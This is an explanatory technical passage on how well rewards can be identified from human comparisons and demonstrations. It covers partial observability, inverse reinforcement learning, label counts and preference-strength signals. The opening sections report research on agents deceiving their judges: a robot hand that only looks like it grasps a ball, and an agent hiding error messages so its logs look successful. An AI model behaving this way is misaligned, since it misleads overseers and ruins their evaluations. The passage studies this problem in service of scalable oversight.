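A judge may also be wrong about what the agent has already done. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the judges approved because it appeared to be grasping it.

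Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a judge who sees an observation o and assigns a probability B(τ|o) to each trajectory τ that might have produced it. The judge then compares expected returns,

(BG)(o) = Σ B(τ|o) G(τ),

in a Bradley-Terry choice. For example, an agent can install a program normally, for a return of 5, or with a command that suppresses error messages, for a return of 1. A successful installation produces the same log either way. If the judge thinks that a normal installation is 90% likely, they value this log at 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6.

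A standard algorithm ignores the difference between what happened and what the judge saw. If each trajectory always produces the same observation, the algorithm learns how good each trajectory looks, up to a constant. It gives both installations a return of 4.6, so the agent has no reason to avoid suppressing errors. When an installation fails, suppressing the errors can even look better than showing them, because the judge may think that the agent never tried to install anything. Lang and colleagues compare a policy that looks best but isn't with a truly best policy that doesn't look best. They prove that the first policy either makes the judge overestimate the return more, or gives up return to make the judge underestimate it less, or does both. It might give up return by filling the log with details that nobody wants, for instance.

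### What remains possible when the beliefs are known

Suppose the algorithm knows both B and the observations. Lang and colleagues prove that a return function fits the labels if and only if it has the form

G + G′ + c,

where c is a constant and G′ satisfies two conditions. Some reward function must produce G′ as its return, and the judge's expectation of G′ must be zero for every observation. In the notation of linear algebra, G′ lies in ker B ∩ im Γ, where Γ is the map from rewards to returns.

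As before, the choice probabilities determine all differences between the judge's values, here (BG)(o). If another return function fits these probabilities, its expected values must differ from the true ones by the same constant c for every observation. Subtracting c from the difference between the two return functions leaves a function G′ whose expected value is zero for every observation. The trajectories in this analysis all have the same length, so a constant reward per step can produce c. Some reward function can therefore produce G′.

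In the installation example, lowering the normal return by 1 and raising the suppressed return by 9 changes the judge's expectation by −0.9 + 0.9 = 0. Returns of 4 and 10 therefore fit the same labels as 5 and 1, but with 4 and 10, suppressing errors is the better choice. Unlike the ambiguity from potential shaping, this ambiguity affects which policy is best, and knowing the judge's beliefs perfectly doesn't remove it.

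Labels can sometimes determine the return up to a constant even when the judge is unsure what happened. In another example by Lang and colleagues, a silent log can mean that the agent installed a package successfully or skipped it. The judge's uncertainty would allow some changes to the returns without changing the labels, but no reward function could produce those changes, because a return has to be the sum of the rewards of the states along the trajectory.

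In four small simulations, the standard algorithm never found the best policy, while one that used the judge's beliefs found it in three. Ambiguity remained in the simulation where the second algorithm failed and in one where it succeeded. Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck.

### What changes when they are not known

If a judge's beliefs could be anything, their choices may not reveal even which outcome has the higher return. A judge who values the log at 4.6 might think that a normal installation is 90% likely and worth 5, and that a suppressed one is worth 1. Their choices about this log would be the same if they thought that a normal installation was 10% likely and worth 1, and that a suppressed one was worth 5.

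Lang and colleagues prove that if correct beliefs would leave no ambiguity, a small error in B causes only a small error in the inferred return function. The size of that second error also depends on B, and it can be large if the judge's expectations barely distinguish some of the returns. There is no such guarantee when ambiguity remains.

The algorithm may also not know exactly what the judge saw, in which case it learns only choice probabilities averaged over the possible observations. These averages are still enough if the algorithm can undo the averaging and the judge's beliefs leave no ambiguity. This holds, for example, when the judge sees noisy versions of the trajectories, the noise is invertible, and the judge updates their beliefs correctly from a prior that rules nothing out.

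Writing down a probability for every possible trajectory is unrealistic, and people surely don't think this way. Lang and Forré replace these probabilities with features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. A trajectory's return is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much the judge likes it. The judge evaluates a trajectory with the same weights, but uses the features they believe are present. Lang and Forré mostly assume that the judge can state this evaluation as a number, and they extend the analysis to choices in a special case in an appendix.

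The weights remain ambiguous if some change to them would alter the return of a trajectory but none of the judge's evaluations. If every video of a hovering hand looks like a grasp, the judge's answers reveal the value of grasping but not of hovering. A video from another angle could reveal both values. In general, the ambiguity disappears if the true features of every trajectory are a weighted sum of the features that the judge believes they see in the observations.

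Lang and Forré also show that the algorithm doesn't need the exact belief model. A broader model is enough if it can represent every combination of returns and evaluations that the true model allows and leaves no ambiguity about the return. They suggest building one from the internal representations of large AI models, which may already contain the features people care about. This proposal is still theoretical. A model that allows more possible beliefs is more likely to include the true ones, but also more likely to leave the return undetermined.

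## How comparisons differ from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from the actions that a demonstrator takes in each state, rather than from people's judgements of behaviour. A demonstrator has to choose before chance decides the outcome, while a judge who compares finished trajectories by their returns already knows it. Demonstrations therefore reveal what an action is worth on average, and comparisons can reveal what each outcome is worth. The average is enough to find the best policy in the same environment, but not if the probabilities of the outcomes change.

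### Three models of a demonstrator

Learning from demonstrations requires a model of how actions arise from rewards, just as learning from comparisons requires a choice model. Skalse and colleagues analyse the three most common models:

- An optimal demonstrator takes only actions with the highest Q*(s,a), their expected return if the best policy follows. If several actions tie for best, this demonstrator sometimes takes each of them.
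- A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes each action with probability proportional to e^(βQ*(s,a)), so costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones.
- An entropy-maximising demonstrator maximises the expected return plus a bonus for being unpredictable. At each step, the bonus is 1/β times the entropy of the action probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread.

In the even-odds gamble with a prize of 1.1, where the risky action is better by 0.05, Boltzmann-rational and entropy-maximising demonstrators with β = 1 both take it 51.2% of the time. They behave differently when some actions leave more options open. Suppose action A leads to a single finishing move worth 1.2, and action B leads to a choice between two finishing moves worth 1 each, without discounting. The Boltzmann-rational demonstrator values B at 1 and chooses A 55% of the time. The entropy-maximising demonstrator adds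 an entropy bonus of ln 2 for the choice between the two moves, so it values B at 1 + ln 2 = 1.69 and chooses B 62% of the time.

Skalse and Abate suggest that people might behave like this because they sometimes make mistakes. For example, someone who could miss a connection may prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route with changes.

### What the action frequencies determine

For an entropy-maximising demonstrator, let V(s) be the highest expected return from state s, including future bonuses, and let π(a|s) be the probability of action a. Let r(s,a) be the action's expected reward, averaged over the possible next states. The action probabilities then satisfy

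(1/β) ln π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s),

where E averages over the next states. Solving for the expected reward gives

r(s,a) = (1/β) ln π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

Unlimited demonstrations determine π but not V. Whatever values V takes in the non-terminal states, this formula gives expected rewards that lead to the same policy. Replacing V with V − Φ adds γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) to the expected reward, which is the average effect of potential shaping. Successor redistribution also leaves the policy unchanged, because only the expected reward appears in the formula. Potential shaping and successor redistribution, alone or combined, are the only changes to the reward that fit the demonstrations.

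The same argument works for a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator if we divide π(a|s) by the probability of the most likely action in that state. The logarithm of this ratio is −β times the action's regret. This demonstrator therefore reveals as much about the reward as a noisy judge who compares one-step segments by regret.

Economists knew a version of this result before it appeared in machine learning. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces it to Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, who in 2002 studied dynamic discrete choice, an economic model of people who plan ahead. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it from finite environments to general state and action spaces, including continuous ones. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) explains that demonstrations show which action is best in a state but not how good it is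 to be in that state.

Optimal demonstrations leave more reward functions possible. We can again choose any values V for the states. The expected rewards then fit if r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] equals V(s) for every optimal action and is lower, by any amount, for every other action. In the gamble, the demonstrator always takes the risky action, which shows that it is better but not by how much. If there were also a safe action that paid 0.02, an optimal demonstrator would never take either safe action, so we couldn't tell which of the two is better, although we could with noisy demonstrators.

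Without the assumption that the demonstrator uses all the best actions, a reward of 0 for everything would explain any behaviour, because it makes every action optimal.

So far we have assumed that we know what the demonstrator would do in every state, but recorded trajectories cover only the states the demonstrator visits. A noisy demonstrator tries every action and eventually visits every reachable state, so only the rewards of unreachable transitions become unconstrained. An optimal demonstrator may never enter large parts of the environment, and the rewards there can be almost anything, as long as they don't make going there worthwhile.

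### Assuming the wrong demonstrator

Suppose we watch the entropy-maximising demonstrator choose between A and B but assume it is Boltzmann-rational. If it chooses B 62% of the time, we would infer that B is better by 0.49, when in fact A is better by 0.2.

Skalse and Abate work out which errors of this kind are harmless. An algorithm that assumes Boltzmann rationality still finds the right optimal policies if the demonstrator tries every action and takes the optimal ones most often. It gets the whole ranking of policies right only if the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, but β may be wrong, because a wrong β only rescales the reward, as it does with comparisons. For an algorithm that assumes an optimal demonstrator, no such error is harmless.

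### When the odds change

The table compares what unlimited data from the even-odds gamble would reveal, assuming that we know β and that the win, the loss and the safe result remain the only outcomes.

| Data | What they reveal | Best action at even odds | Best action with a 40% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of trajectories | Win is 1.1 above safe, loss is 1.0 below | Risky | Safe |
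| Boltzmann-rational demonstrations | Risky action is better by 0.05 | Risky | Unknown |
| Optimal demonstrations | Risky action is better | Risky | Unknown |
| Noiseless comparisons of trajectories | Win above safe, safe above loss | Unknown | Unknown |

With a 40% chance of winning, the risky action is worth −0.16. Someone with the noisy comparisons can calculate this from the separate rewards. The Boltzmann-rational demonstrations fit any rewards w for winning and 0.1 − w for losing, if the safe result is worth 0. At the new odds, the risky action would then be worth

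0.4w + 0.6(0.1 − w) = 0.06 − 0.2w.

This is −0.16 for the true prize of 1.1, but it is positive for any w below 0.3. The demonstrator would adapt to the new odds and take the risky action only 46% of the time, but an algorithm given only the old demonstrations can't predict this.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, whatever expected rewards we choose for the actions whose transition probabilities have changed, some reward function fits the old demonstrations and gives exactly those expected rewards in the new environment. For each such action, the rewards of the possible next states must satisfy two linear equations, one setting their average under the old probabilities and the other setting it under the new ones. The two sets of probabilities differ and each sums to 1, so neither is a multiple of the other and the equations always have a solution. For example, setting the reward for winning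 to −24.7 and the reward for losing to 24.8 makes the risky action worth 5 at the new odds. The theorem applies to all three kinds of demonstration, and to any other data that successor redistribution doesn't change.

Skalse and Abate illustrate the problem with a robot on a slippery grid. When it tries to go right, it moves straight right, diagonally up-right or diagonally down-right with equal probability. Its other three actions slip in the same way. Suppose the demonstrations show that going right is worth 1 on average, going left −1, and going up or down 0. One reward function that fits gives 1 for every step that ends further right. Another gives −1 for a step straight right and 2 for a diagonal step to the right, which also averages 1. Both reverse the signs for steps to the left. If the floor is no longer slippery, going right earns 1 under the first function and −1 under the second.

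They also prove that after even a tiny change in the transition probabilities, two reward functions that fit the same demonstrations can rank the policies in the new environment in almost opposite orders. But a small change has this effect only when rewards are extreme. With a 49% chance of winning, the risky action is worth 5 only if the reward for winning is about −247. If we knew that every reward was between −2 and 2, the risky action would be worth between 0.011 and 0.089, so it would remain the best choice. With a 40% chance of winning, the same bound would allow any value from −0.34 to 0.44. Knowing the plausible size of rewards therefore helps with small changes but not with large ones.

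Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories avoid the problem because potential shaping preserves the best policy for any transition probabilities. They don't help if the change makes new transitions possible, because nobody has compared trajectories that contain those transitions.

Comparisons of whole trajectories also don't ensure that the agent chooses correctly after the discount factor changes, as a variation on another of Skalse and Abate's examples shows. An agent can finish directly for a reward of 0, or go through a middle state for rewards of 0.3 and then 0. With γ = 0.9, changing the rewards on the longer route to 9.3 and then −10 leaves its return the same, because 9.3 − 0.9 × 10 = 0.3. Neither demonstrations nor comparisons of whole trajectories can distinguish these two reward functions. If γ rises to 0.95, the longer route returns −0.2 under the altered rewards, so the agent finishes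 directly, although the route still returns 0.3 under the original rewards. Noisy comparisons of single steps would prevent this mistake.

### Demonstrations in several environments

Demonstrations at different odds can also reveal the reward for each outcome. The demonstrator's choices at even odds show that w + l = 0.1, where w is the reward for winning and l is the reward for losing. At a 40% chance of winning, they show that 0.4w + 0.6l = −0.16. The only solution is w = 1.1 and l = −1.0.

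*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies which environments to use when demonstrations are hard to obtain. For instance, a laboratory can easily change the weight or friction of the objects a robot handles, but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. The method first collects demonstrations in each available environment in turn. Once it has a rough estimate of the reward, it selects the environment where the next demonstration is expected to be most informative, which is the one where behaviour depends most strongly on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

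Villin and colleagues prove that after n rounds, the loss from using the learned reward falls roughly in proportion to 1/n across the available environments. Having more environments doesn't slow this decline. The proof assumes an entropy-maximising demonstrator with a known β, and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. In environments outside the available set, some error may remain however many demonstrations the method collects. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives.

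### Ordering and combining data sources

Skalse and colleagues compare data sources by whether one can replace another. One source is no more ambiguous than another if any two reward functions that produce the same data from the first also produce the same data from the second. Each source in the table is no more ambiguous than those below it. The last column assumes that no new transitions become possible.

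| Data source | What remains open | Best policy in the same environment | Best policy at new odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of segments of any length | Impossible transitions | Yes | Yes |
| Exact returns of whole trajectories | Unreachable transitions, shaping with potential 0 at every start | Yes | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Unreachable transitions, k-initial shaping | Yes | Yes |
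| Trajectories of a noisy demonstrator | Unreachable transitions, any shaping, successor redistribution | Yes | No |
| Trajectories of an optimal demonstrator | Anything that keeps the same actions optimal in the visited states | Yes | No |

For a fixed environment, all five sources are therefore enough to find an optimal policy if the choice model is right and γ is known. The five don't include noiseless comparisons, which can leave the optimal policy undetermined, or noisy comparisons of equally long segments, which can miss a constant shift in the reward.

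The order is only partial, since for some pairs of sources neither can replace the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two such sources always leaves less ambiguity than either leaves alone. This is because, for each source, some change to the reward leaves that source's data unchanged but alters the other's, so adding the other source rules that change out.

For example, optimal demonstrations in the gamble show that the win and the loss are together worth more than two safe results. Noiseless comparisons show that the win is better than the safe result and the loss is worse. With both, we know that the risky action is best whenever the chance of winning is 50% or more. Neither source alone is enough for this conclusion, because the demonstrations would also fit rewards of −1.0 for winning and 1.1 for losing, and the comparisons would also fit a reward of 0.01 for winning.

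Combining choices between lotteries with Boltzmann-rational demonstrations can also determine rewards that neither determines alone. The lotteries show that the win is 1.1 times as far above the safe result as the loss is below it, but they don't fix the unit. If β is known, the demonstrations show that the risky action is better than the safe one by 0.05 in units of the reward. Only a win of 1.1 and a loss of −1.0 satisfy both conditions.

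Skalse and colleagues are cautious about how much such combinations will help, because most sources seem to have similar kinds of ambiguity within one environment. They expect data from several environments to be useful, and the later work on choosing environments supports this.

### Rewards that depend only on state and action

If rewards depend only on the state and the action, successor redistribution is impossible on its own. Skalse and colleagues conclude in an appendix that, in this case, Boltzmann-rational policies and noisy comparisons of whole trajectories leave the same ambiguity about the reward. Their conclusion isn't true in general, even if we ignore unreachable transitions.

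Potential shaping never changes a Boltzmann-rational policy, but it can change the probabilities of noisy comparisons between trajectories that start in different states. When all trajectories are compared, the only potential shaping that preserves these probabilities is k-initial shaping, which gives every initial state the same potential k. If both trajectories in every pair start in the same state, any potential shaping preserves them.

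Random transitions cause a second problem, even with a single starting state. We can rewrite the gamble so that every reward depends only on the state and the action. The risky action now gives a reward of 0 and leads to a "won" or a "lost" state. Each of these states has only one action, which gives 1.1 in the "won" state or −1.0 in the "lost" state and ends the task. There is no discounting. The demonstrator has no choice to make after the gamble, so the demonstrations would fit final rewards of 0.06 and 0.04 just as well. Noisy comparisons of the win with the loss would still distinguish the two pairs of rewards.

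The altered payments come from potential shaping and successor redistribution together. Shaping with potentials of 1.04 in the "won" state and −1.04 in the "lost" state turns the final payments into 0.06 and 0.04. It also adds 1.04 or −1.04 to the reward for the risky action, depending on the outcome. Redistribution replaces these two amounts with their average, 0, so the new reward again depends only on the state and the action. Skalse and Abate later pointed out that this works for any potential. The combined change turns R(s,a) into

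R(s,a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s).

The claim of equal ambiguity does hold if transitions are deterministic and both trajectories in a pair start in the same state. Language models meet these conditions when judges compare two answers to the same prompt. Without discounting, an entropy-maximising demonstrator writes each complete answer with probability proportional to e^(βG), where G is the answer's return. With β = 1, this demonstrator would write an answer with a return of 2 about 2.72 times as often as one with a return of 1. A Bradley-Terry judge would prefer the answer with the higher return at the same odds.

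In theory, we could therefore learn the same differences in return from unlimited data of either kind. But hardly anyone writes the same long answer twice, so we can't measure directly from demonstrations how often people write a given answer. With comparisons, we can choose two answers and ask people to compare them as often as we like.

### Learning an order of policies

We can rank policies without uniquely identifying the reward function. Boltzmann-rational demonstrations with an unknown β determine the reward function up to potential shaping, successor redistribution and positive scaling. These are exactly the changes that preserve the order of all policies, so the demonstrations determine only that order.

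In *The Feedback-Operator Theorem*, Saravanan asks when feedback of any kind determines such an order. The theorem describes each policy by a list of its consequences, such as the expected numbers of wins and losses. Feedback provides information about the differences between these lists. It determines the order if and only if any two possible differences that produce the same feedback also imply the same answer about which policy is better.

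In the even-odds gamble, a policy that takes the risky action more often always adds equal numbers of wins and losses, so the feedback only has to show whether a win and a loss together are better than two safe results.

The theorem also covers orders with several requirements, such as one that counts a policy as better than another only if it is at least as fast and at least as safe. Saravanan proves that for many such orders, the feedback must reveal the difference on every requirement. If the feedback is noisy, the requirement hardest to measure largely determines how difficult the order is to learn. The order based on speed and safety ranks neither policy above the other when one is faster and the other is safer. A reward function ranks every pair of policies by expected return, so no reward function can represent this order, even though feedback can identify it.

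## Which comparisons to ask for and how many labels they take

Most of the results so far assume unlimited labels on every pair of segments or trajectories. In practice, a project can collect labels for only some of the pairs, and only a limited number for each. The choice of pairs determines which rewards the labels can reveal and how many labels it takes to measure them.

### Connected comparisons

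We can draw each trajectory as a point and each compared pair as a link between two points. In the gamble, a Bradley-Terry judge's choices on two links show that the win's return is 1.1 above the safe result's and the loss's is 1.0 below it. These two links determine all three returns up to a constant, so comparing the win with the loss would only confirm that their returns differ by 2.1. In general, n trajectories need n − 1 links, placed so that a path connects any two trajectories.

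Without the second link, the loss could have any return. Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, point out that if nobody compares items from one group with items from another, no amount of data can determine how the two groups rank against each other. Each group then has its own unknown constant, as each prompt does when judges compare only answers to the same prompt. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, give the example of a dataset that compares poems only with poems and code only with code. A reward model trained on it will still assign scores to a poem and a program, but the labels provide no basis for comparing those scores.

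### When sampled labels have no best fit

Connected links are enough if we know the choice probabilities, but a finite sample of labels may not be. Suppose a judge compares the win with the safe result ten times and picks the win every time. If the probability of picking the win is 0.750, this happens about 6% of the time. The higher we set the return of the win, the more likely these labels become, so no finite return fits them best.

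Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and L. R. Ford in 1957 found the condition that prevents this. For any two items A and B, there must be a chain of wins from A to B, in which A has beaten some item, that item has beaten another, and so on until one has beaten B. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) describes this as a graph with an arrow from each item to every item it has beaten at least once, where it must be possible to follow the arrows from any item to any other.

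With only two links in the gamble, the fitted gaps are therefore finite only if the safe result beats the win at least once and the loss beats the safe result at least once. With ten labels per pair, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of these doesn't happen. If the judge also compares the win with the loss, a single mistaken vote for the loss is enough to keep the gaps finite, because it completes a cycle: the loss beats the win, the win beats the safe result, and the safe result beats the loss. A noiseless judge never makes such a mistake, so the fitted gaps grow without limit.

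Bong and Rinaldo prove a condition under which the chains of wins are likely to exist. For 100 items whose returns differ by at most 2.1, with β = 1, their theorem guarantees that the chains exist with a probability of at least 80% if each of the 4,950 pairs gets one label. If the largest difference is 5, the same guarantee requires about 14 labels per pair. The bound is conservative, so fewer labels are often enough.

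Butler and Whelan show in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* that a simple graph procedure allows a complete analysis even when some estimates don't exist. Jayasinghe and colleagues instead start from a prior distribution over the returns, which keeps every estimate finite. But when every label favors the same side, the estimated size of the gap in returns depends heavily on the prior.

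### Comparisons as equations

In *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback*, Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2026) work out how many pairs it takes to find a reward function that predicts the judge's choices between all trajectories. Their tasks have S states, A actions, H steps and no discounting. The reward can depend on the step, state and action, so there are HSA unknown rewards.

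We can write each pair of trajectories as a row with one entry for each unknown reward. The entry is 1 if only the first trajectory collects that reward, −1 if only the second does, and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the row by the list of rewards gives the difference in return. We can also get this difference by applying the inverse of the link function to the probability that the first trajectory is preferred. The rows for a set of pairs form a matrix, so finding the rewards means solving a system of linear equations.

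Their smallest example has one step, two states and two actions, so there are four rewards. A query chain compares each reward with the next. The table adds probabilities to the example for a judge with β = 1.

| Pair | r₁ | r₂ | r₃ | r₄ | Choice probability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.750 | 1.1 |
| Second and third | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.731 | 1.0 |
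| Third and fourth | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.622 | 0.5 |
| Convention | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – | 0 |

The last row sets r₄ to 0, and solving the rows above it in turn gives r₃ = 0.5, r₂ = 1.5 and r₁ = 2.6. Adding the same number to all four rewards would fit equally well. The solution also predicts that the judge prefers the first option to the fourth with probability 0.931, although nobody compared that pair.

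For longer tasks, we can compare two trajectories that differ only at one step, so that the rewards from all other steps cancel. Each step needs its own chain of SA − 1 pairs, for a total of H(SA − 1). Drago and colleagues prove that fewer pairs are not enough in general. The comparisons can't determine a constant added to all rewards at a given step, because every trajectory collects exactly one reward at each step. Adding such constants is a case of k-initial potential shaping where the potential depends only on the step number.

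With three states, three actions and five steps, 40 pairs are enough for 45 rewards. So few are enough because we assume that returns are sums of rewards. If each of the 59,049 possible trajectories could have any value, linking them all would take 59,048 pairs.

The count also assumes that we can show the judge any sequence of states and actions. Drago and colleagues list this as a limitation, since producing a given trajectory in a real environment can take a lot of resources. It may also be impossible, because changing one action usually changes the states that follow.

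### Sorting with a noiseless judge

A noiseless judge reveals only an order, so the rewards at each step have to be sorted. Two rewards that are neighbours in the order can be ranked only by comparing them directly. If we must fix the list of pairs in advance, we don't know which rewards will be neighbours, so we need every pair. Drago and colleagues therefore get a minimum of HSA(SA − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 180 in the example with five steps.

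If we choose each pair after seeing the earlier answers, we can skip any pair whose answer follows from them. The minimum number of comparisons is then of the order of HSA log₂(SA), as for any sorting problem. Nine rewards have 362,880 possible orders, and each answer at best halves the number that remain, so sorting them takes at least 19 comparisons per step, or 95 for all five steps.

Leaving out one necessary pair can cause a large loss. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 10, and nobody compares actions A and B, which are neighbours in the order. The labels then fit a reward of 10 for A and 0 for B as well as the reverse, so an agent that picks the wrong action could lose 10, the largest possible reward (R_max). Drago and colleagues state that the worst-case error is also R_max. But they define error as the distance to the nearest reward function that fits the complete labels, which makes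 it only R_max/2, because giving both actions about 5 is never more than 5 off.

Both counts are minimums, because sorting the rewards at each step doesn't determine the order of their sums over several steps. A noiseless judge therefore also has to compare trajectories that differ at several steps.

### Why near-even pairs help

With a noisy judge, we estimate each choice probability p from n labels. The inverse link for Bradley-Terry has a slope of 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at p = 0.5 and about 100 at p = 0.99. An error of 0.005 in the observed frequency therefore changes the inferred gap by 0.02 at p = 0.5 but by about 0.5 at p = 0.99. Frequencies near 0 or 1 vary less from sample to sample, but this only partly offsets the steeper slope. The standard error of the inferred gap is about 1/√(np(1 − p)). The table shows how many labels reduce it to 0.1, again for β = 1.

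| True gap | Choice probability | Slope of inverse link | Labels for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 4.0 | 400 |
| 1.1 | 0.750 | 5.3 | 530 |
| 2.1 | 0.891 | 10.3 | 1,030 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 150 | 15,000 |

Drago and colleagues rate a set of pairs by its index, the smallest p(1 − p) in the set, which is at most 1/4. The chain with the highest index sorts the rewards and compares each with its neighbour. They find it slightly odd that the most similar options make the best questions, and suggest that this may be a limitation of Bradley-Terry for this task. Their upper bound on the number of labels grows with the inverse square of the index. This overstates how many labels lopsided pairs need, because frequencies near 0 or 1 vary less and the bound doesn't account for this. The bound also grows with the fourth power of SA, partly because errors add up along a chain.

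Nobody knows the best chain in advance, so the algorithm first searches for it. In each round, it queries every remaining pair once. It then drops a pair if the optimistic estimate for every chain containing it is worse than the best pessimistic estimate for any chain. In simulations with three states, three actions, five steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the search took about 4,300 rounds to come within 10% of the best index. When it only had to come within a factor of two, it took about 340 rounds, and the chains were almost as good.

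The learned rewards led to near-optimal policies in these simulations, but each round starts with 180 questions, so no human judge could answer them all. Knox and colleagues needed only about 181 labels in total to get a near-optimal policy in their delivery task. Their goal was simpler because a policy needs accurate rewards only where the agent is likely to go, while Drago and colleagues want accurate rewards everywhere.

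Comparing neighbours isn't always the best use of labels. In the four-reward chain, 1,000 labels on each neighbouring pair give the gap between the first and fourth rewards with a standard error of 0.12. Spending all 3,000 labels on comparing those two directly would reduce it to 0.07, but would give no information about the two rewards in between. Measuring one large gap through intermediate items takes the fewest labels for a given standard error when neighbouring items differ by about 2.4, so that the better one is chosen with probability 0.92.

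### How many labels the gamble takes

To tell a prize of 1.1 from one of 0.9, we have to distinguish a choice probability of 0.750 from one of 0.711. With about 500 labels, the gap between these probabilities is two standard errors. But if the true probability is 0.750, a test with that many labels would rule out 0.711 only about half the time. Raising this to 80% takes about 1,000 labels.

That calculation assumes we know the loss and the noise scale. If we know neither, we have to determine whether the gain of 1.1 exceeds the loss of 1.0. With the same standards, this takes about 8,200 labels for each of the two pairs, or more than 16,000 in total.

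Labels from a judge who makes fewer mistakes can be either more informative or less. If the loss is known, telling the two prizes apart would take about 480 labels from a judge with β = 2.4, but about 50,000 from a judge with β = 10. At β = 10, mistakes are so rare that a smaller sample would contain too few to estimate their rate.

Rankings need far fewer labels. Jayasinghe and colleagues cite an analysis of 101 datasets in which judges compared pieces of student work. It found that about 10 comparisons per piece are generally enough for reliable results. In their own simulations, picking the pairs with the most uncertain outcomes worked best at low to moderate noise, but at the highest noise levels it was better to pick pairs expected to spread the estimated scores further apart relative to the uncertainty in those scores.

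### Choosing pairs for a reward model

Reward models for language compute the reward in their last layer as a weighted sum of features rather than learning a separate number for every answer, so a label on one pair also provides information about others. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) show in *Reviving The Classics* that a label is most informative when the two answers have very different features and the judge is still unsure which is better. If the answers are nearly identical, the judge is unsure but the label provides little information because the features barely differ. A label also provides little information when the choice is almost certain, and they give the example of a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player.

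One method sums a matrix of squared feature differences over the chosen pairs, weighting each pair by p(1 − p), where p is the choice probability under the current reward model. It picks the pairs that give this matrix the largest determinant, which minimizes the volume of the remaining uncertainty about the weights. In tests of eight selection rules on three language models and two datasets, two rules from classical experimental design performed best and most consistently. Including comparisons across prompts further improved label efficiency.

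Selecting pairs can also make a judge's biases matter more. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) studies language models that label pairs in place of people. The models' errors may cancel out over an ordinary mix of pairs but not over the selected ones. For example, a judge might overrate long answers about code and underrate long poems. If most of the selected pairs are about code, the reward model will learn to prefer long answers.

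### Signals of preference strength

A judge may also reveal how strongly they prefer one option, for example by answering quickly. In the gamble, one reliable sign that the gain is larger than the cost would replace the 16,000 labels.

ResponseRank, the method of Kaufmann and colleagues, uses such signals without assuming a formula that converts seconds into reward differences. It ranks comparisons by strength, but only within groups where the signal means roughly the same thing, such as the answers of one annotator. The strength s of a comparison is the winner's reward minus the loser's, and an anchor with strength 0 is added at the bottom of each ranking. The model builds the ranking from the top down, choosing each entry from those that remain with probability proportional to eˢ. With a single comparison, the probability that it ranks above the anchor is eˢ/(eˢ + 1), which is Bradley-Terry.

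Suppose a reward function gives two comparisons strengths of 1.7 and 0.5. If the judge answered the first one faster, the observed ranking has probability 0.42 under this reward function and 0.17 under one with the strengths swapped. Bradley-Terry gives the two choices a joint probability of 0.53 under either reward function, so these choices alone can't distinguish them. With enough different options, the complete order of strengths determines the rewards up to a positive factor and a constant, even when the judge never makes a mistake.

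Kaufmann and colleagues first tested the method on simulated judges, with 50 comparisons per run and random differences in speed between annotators. It matched the Bradley-Terry results with 61–83% of the data. For a judge who follows Bradley-Terry, the correlation of the learned gaps between items with the true ones rose from 0.53 to 0.68, but it fell to 0.38 when they ranked all annotators' response times together. For a judge who never errs, plain Bradley-Terry training reached 0.53. Such a judge's binary labels give only the order of the items, so some of that correlation probably comes from the network's tendency to learn smooth functions.

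Results on real data depended on the signal. MultiPref is a dataset of about 10,000 pairs of answers, each labeled by four people. The table shows reward models' scores on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark.

| Training signal | Score |
|---|---|
| Choices only (Bradley-Terry) | 52.6 |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6 |
| Stated strength ("slight" or "clear") | 53.2 |
| Response time | 47.2 |
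| Random strengths | 47.7 |

Using response time to measure preference strength did no better than using random strengths, and both did worse than using no strength signal. The annotators also had to write justifications, so their response times included much more than the choice. Longer texts took longer to judge, but response time was almost unrelated to how much the annotators agreed. The small gain from using stated strength was not statistically significant.

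With agreement, the method needed about 30% fewer pairs to match Bradley-Terry. But measuring agreement takes four labels per pair, while the Bradley-Terry model used one, so the method needed almost three times as many labels in total. Agreement is therefore most useful where a project already collects several labels per pair. Using the same agreement scores as target probabilities for Bradley-Terry raised its score by only 0.5 points, which was not significant, so the extra labels alone don't explain the improvement.
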